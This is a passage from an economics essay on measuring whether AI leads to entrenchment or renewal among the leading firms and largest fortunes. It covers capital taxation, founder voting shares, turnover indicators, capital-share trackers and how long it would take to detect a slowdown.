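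Countries could agree on a common tax, but a tax haven that refused to join might attract so much capital that it outgrew the others. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel doubt that such pressure would work on a haven with the world's largest economy.

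Albrecht argues that even a perfectly enforced world tax could hurt workers. If savers require a 5% return after tax and the tax takes half of their return, investments have to earn 10% before tax. Firms then use less capital, each worker produces less and wages fall. This objection matters most while wages still make up much of people's income. It also concerns workers' living standards more than the ranking of fortunes, because a tax on only the largest fortunes can narrow their lead over challengers even if it makes the economy smaller. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does now.

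### Giving away the wealth and keeping the vote

A person can also drop out of the wealth rankings without losing power. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of stock that separate economic rights from voting rights in different ways. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could take six of them off the *Forbes* 400.

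The founders' control does not depend on that equity. A company the seven founders own together will hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and no right to profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock cannot dilute that vote. Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. Public shareholders will divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

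The founders don't have complete control. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, and the Class F share follows the public's votes if most of the founders cannot agree. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's special share has no expiry date.

Giving can also move concentrated wealth without breaking it up. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, and a foundation that spent slowly in a high-return economy could become richer than its donors had been. Separate voting shares are also becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. As such arrangements spread, a list of the richest people becomes a less reliable guide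 to who controls the largest companies.

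## Measurements that would distinguish entrenchment from renewal

No single statistic can show whether turnover among dominant firms and fortunes is ending, because a fortune can outlast the company that produced it, and a founder can give away the fortune but keep voting control of the company. The table lists ten measures that together could show it. Renewal means that leading firms and people, including those that AI brought to the top, keep losing their places at least as often as leaders did in the past.

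| Measure | Under entrenchment | Under renewal | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' displacement hazard | Falls well below its past range and stays there | Stays in its past range or rises | Lags |
| Dispersion of firms' growth rates | Narrows | Holds steady or widens | Fairly early |
| Months by which followers trail the best AI model | Lengthen year after year | Stay few | Leads |
| AI developers' profit margins as quality-adjusted prices fall | Rise, because costs fall faster than prices | Stay thin, because prices follow costs down | Leads |
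| Share of the top firms' value in firms under 15 years old | Jumps, then falls as the winners age without successors | Stays high, because later firms keep arriving | Lags |
| Share of promising start-ups bought before they compete | Rises | Holds steady or falls | Leads |
| Yearly entry to rich lists | Falls for several years | Stays near its past average | Lags |
| Share of newcomers to rich lists without prior wealth | Falls | Holds steady or rises | Lags |
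| Gap in returns between large and small fortunes | Widens | Stays small or closes | Leads |
| Private share of corporate capital | Rises, and small savers cannot buy in | Falls, or small savers gain access | Leads |

### Margins, takeovers and returns

A leading firm can cut its prices and still become more profitable, so falling prices don't necessarily indicate competition. Suppose a developer charges $15 for a unit of AI service that costs $10 to supply, a margin of 33%. A year later, the same quality costs $2 to supply. At a price of $3 the margin is still 33%, but at $7.50, half the old price, it is 73%. The OECD's price index has fallen by about half each year, which would fit either a steady margin or a rising one.

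Accounting rules can distort margins too. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that firms book most of their spending on building models and preparing data as ordinary running costs, although it creates long-lived assets. A firm with sales of 100, running costs of 60 and a new model that cost 50 reports a loss of 10. If it spread the 50 over five years, it would report a profit of 30. A developer can therefore seem to face strong competition while it is building quickly and seem like a monopolist once it slows down, even if the competition hasn't changed.

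The takeover measure needs a list of start-ups drawn up in advance. An analyst could list every AI start-up that raised more than $100 million in a given year, then count how many had been absorbed by incumbents five years later, including those whose technology an incumbent licensed and whose founders it hired. A list made afterwards would miss promising start-ups that were absorbed before they became well known.

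Corporate groups create a similar problem for the displacement hazard. The OECD's *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* accounts for links between firms in the same group. Otherwise, a parent whose new subsidiary outsold its old one would count as a displaced leader.

A useful measure of the return gap compares what fortunes earn before spending, taxes and gifts. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with an endowment's initial size. Endowments are easier to study than families because they publish accounts and have no heirs to divide them. But they also invest for the very long run, unlike most families.

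Trammell and Patel measure the private share of corporate capital using Federal Reserve data on closely held shares in American companies outside finance. This measure can fall without small savers gaining much. When a giant such as SpaceX lists, the private share drops at once, but the company's early backers keep the gains from its fastest growth, and the next start-up is as closed to small savers as before. Data on how large companies are when they list would help to show whether a fall in the private share reflects earlier access for small savers or only the late listing of a few giants.

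### Leading and lagging signs

A longer follower lag or a wave of takeovers weakens challengers immediately. Their growth then slows over several years before the number overtaking a leader falls. The hazard of a leader being overtaken and the age of the leading firms therefore respond late.

The dispersion of firms' growth rates is a useful compromise between speed and relevance. With 400 firms and a true dispersion of 20%, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall to 16% would show within a year. The effect on turnover would take much longer to appear. In the random growth model, the same fall would cut the chance that a rival starting at half a firm's size is ahead of it after ten years from 22% to 17%. Real growth rates include more extreme values than the sampling error calculation allows, and dispersion jumps in crises, so two or three years of data would be safer.

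An even earlier sign could come from inside the AI developers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of spending on AI research and how researchers divide their time. A developer that spends $2 billion on researchers and $8 billion on compute has a capital share of 80%. If the share rose to 95% at the leader and stayed at 80% at its followers, automated research could be widening the leader's advantage. If it rose at every developer, followers might still have as good a chance of overtaking the leader as before. The share also rises when chips become more expensive, so it needs to be compared with the amount of compute used.

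Leading indicators give earlier warning but also more false alarms. For example, the lag between the leader and its followers could double without protecting the leader's sales if most customers were happy with last year's models.

### Whether capital can reproduce itself

Trammell and Patel's argument about frozen fortunes depends on capital being able to multiply without labour. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy was approaching that point. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a tracker by Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Philip Trammell, uses three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock.

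The tracker leaves out whether capital and labour are gross substitutes, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* adds that the elasticity of substitution between them may not even be stable. The tracker also leaves out the ratio of capital to output. This ratio could rise if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but under full automation it would eventually fall as each machine produced more and more. Nordhaus's remaining sign was productivity growth that the national accounts miss, for which there is no regular source.

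The tracker's most direct test of self-replication is the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the part of each dollar spent on a good that ends up with owners of capital rather than workers, counting every supplier down the chain. For good j it can be written as

cⱼ = kⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼcᵢ

where kⱼ is the part of the dollar that goes to owners in the industry itself, and aᵢⱼ is the part that the industry spends on inputs from industry i.

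Suppose robot makers pay 30 cents of each dollar to their owners, 10 cents to workers and 60 cents for chips. Chipmakers pay 50 cents to owners, 10 cents to workers and 40 cents for robots. The adjusted share is then 79% for robots and 82% for chips. If the robot makers replace all their workers and their owners take the extra 10 cents, the robot share rises only to 92%, because chipmakers still employ people. The share reaches 100% when neither industry employs anyone, and robots and chips can then be used to make each other without labour.

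Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that the capital share in American computers and electronics has been stable at around 50%. The highest capital share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. These figures are a better guide to self-replication than the national capital share. The national share could fall even after machines took over whole supply chains, if people spent most of their extra income on services performed by humans.

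The adjusted share also has weaknesses. National accounts generally treat profits as income from capital, so a chipmaker that raised its prices would push the share up without automating anything. Profits missing from the accounts would push it down. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that official figures miss most of Nvidia's US-generated income. It estimates that this causes an error of about 0.3 percentage points in GDP growth, which it thinks could grow to 2 points by 2028. If most of the missing income is profit, the share for electronics is probably too low.

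Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) grades 12 series by comparing the latest year's average with simulated histories. A value at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. In May, the tracker showed three mild signs and two strong ones. By July, real interest rates had also reached the mild grade, bringing the number of mild signs to four.

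Six of the 12 series have reached at least the mild grade, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. But several of them overlap, such as electricity generation and total energy use. The simulations also hold each trend flat after 2010, so a series can reach the top grade just by continuing to rise as it did before. Both of the strong signs, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, are series that kept rising in this way. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

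Prices may give an earlier signal than these totals. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and how quickly its rental price changes. A falling rental price would suggest that new supply is reducing existing owners' returns. Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although better chips had since come out. Higher rents favour those who already own chips, at least while the shortage lasts.

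*AI industrial takeoff* uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how quickly physical capital could reproduce itself in a closed loop once labour is automated. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. These calculations assume that machines have already replaced labour, so they cannot be used to test whether that is happening. But an economy that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times as large after a decade, so lagging measures may be too slow.

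### Misleading signs

Concentration can rise while turnover is high, so Gomez's decomposition is more informative than the top group's total share. A burst of young firms and founders is also ambiguous, because one preceded the long dominance of the industrial firms founded around 1900. Today's AI newcomers are therefore consistent with both entrenchment and renewal. Better evidence will come when firms founded in the 2030s try to displace them. If most of the firms that replace fallen AI leaders also come from the first AI wave, the industrial pattern is repeating.

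The median age of the leading firms can be tracked over time to check for entrenchment. But a rapid rise can mean that a generation of firms has become entrenched even though the individual firms in it have not, as happened in American industry.

Market valuations can reverse before sales change. Suppose the 20 most valuable firms are worth $40 trillion, and two young AI firms account for $4 trillion, or 10%, of that. If investors halve their valuations of those two firms, the young firms' share drops to about 5%, even if no customer changes supplier. The age limit also creates a false signal. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, will leave the under-15 group at the end of 2030 however well it is doing. Tracking sales as well as market value, and founding dates as well as an age limit, would reduce both problems.

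### How long detection takes

If 40 of 400 people normally leave a rich list each year, that number typically varies by about six through chance. A fall to 20 would be about three standard deviations below normal, so it would be detectable within a year.

But exits cluster, because a market swing hits many fortunes at once. Suppose the yearly risk of exit averages 10% but varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The number of exits per year then has a standard deviation of about 13. A year with 20 exits is only 1.5 standard deviations below average, so it would take about four such years to give the same confidence, even if each year's swing were independent of the last.

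Turnover among industry leaders takes longer to assess. The top four firms in each of 100 industries also make a group of 400, but at Bessen's recent rate, about 40 of them lose their places over four years rather than one year. A further halving of that rate would therefore take at least four years to detect.

Detecting a slowdown in turnover among the very largest firms can take decades. If one firm normally drops out of the top ten every two years, five drop out in an average decade. The table compares this rate with a rate half as high and with a freeze, in which each firm has a 0.5% chance of dropping out each year.

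| True rate | Average exits in ten years | Chance of two or fewer | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 12% | 4% |
| Half the normal rate | 2.5 | 54% | 29% |
| Freeze | 0.5 | 99% | 91% |

Two exits in a decade would be weak evidence of entrenchment. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that the exit rate had halved, and an 80% chance that it hadn't changed, should raise the 20% to just over 50% after seeing two or fewer exits. Requiring one exit or none before concluding that the rate had halved would reduce false alarms to 4%, but would miss a real halving 71% of the time. Detecting a halving four times out of five, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 40 years, while a freeze would probably be detectable within ten.

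### Readings that would justify a conclusion

The thresholds in this table are judgements. Each conclusion needs evidence about outcomes as well as causes, except the one about AI developers, because their market is too young to have a normal rate of turnover.

| Conclusion | Readings that would justify it |
|---|---|
| The leading AI developers are becoming entrenched | The follower lag, including private models, lengthens for at least two years, margins rise as costs fall, and incumbents absorb more of the promising start-ups |
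| Leading firms in general are becoming entrenched | The hazard halves across many industries and stays down for two four-year periods, dispersion narrows, and few firms founded after the first AI wave reach the top |
| Fortunes are freezing | Permanent departures from rich lists stay near 0.5% a year for a decade, newcomers without prior wealth become rare, and the return gap widens |
| Renewal is continuing | Hazards for firms and fortunes stay in their past ranges for a decade, and those displaced include leaders that rose with AI |
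| The evidence is still ambiguous | Many young AI firms and founders reach the top, but hazards have not clearly changed |

Turnover may be high among leading firms but low among fortunes, or the reverse. If the leading firms keep changing but the rich list does not, the rich most likely hold broad portfolios that include the new leaders as well as the old ones. If the rich list changes but the same founders keep special voting shares, control has become more entrenched than wealth.

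Combining all the measurements into one score would hide such differences. *A scorecard of industry competition* (Abele, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025) merges several measures to rank 127 European industries, which can help a regulator decide where to look. But a short follower lag and a high profit margin could cancel out in an average, even though together they would suggest that customers are staying with the leader despite good alternatives.

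### Data nobody yet collects

The largest gap in current measurements concerns unreleased models. Public benchmarks cannot show how far ahead a leader's best private model is, and METR's visit to Anthropic covered only one company, with much of the evidence redacted. Regular outside tests of the best internal model at every leading developer would show how far followers actually trail the leader.

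Nobody keeps a register of promising AI start-ups that records what happened to each product and team after a takeover or a licensing deal. There also seems to be no regular public series on what American fortunes of different sizes earn before taxes and spending. Trusts and private holdings would make such a series hard to compile without tax records.

Surveys show whether a firm uses AI, but little about how much it uses. Brookings proposes an index based on AI providers' own usage records, converted into a common unit and broken down by industry and region. To show whether AI is helping challengers, the index would also need to include each customer's size and age.

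Economists also lack data on how much people will pay to keep humans involved in a service, which affects whether labour keeps a large share of income. In the interview with Patel, Alex Imas suggested asking people what they would pay for a service that machines perform entirely and for the same service with a person doing one of the tasks. Patel replied that many fully automated goods don't exist yet, so no survey can measure how much of them people will want.
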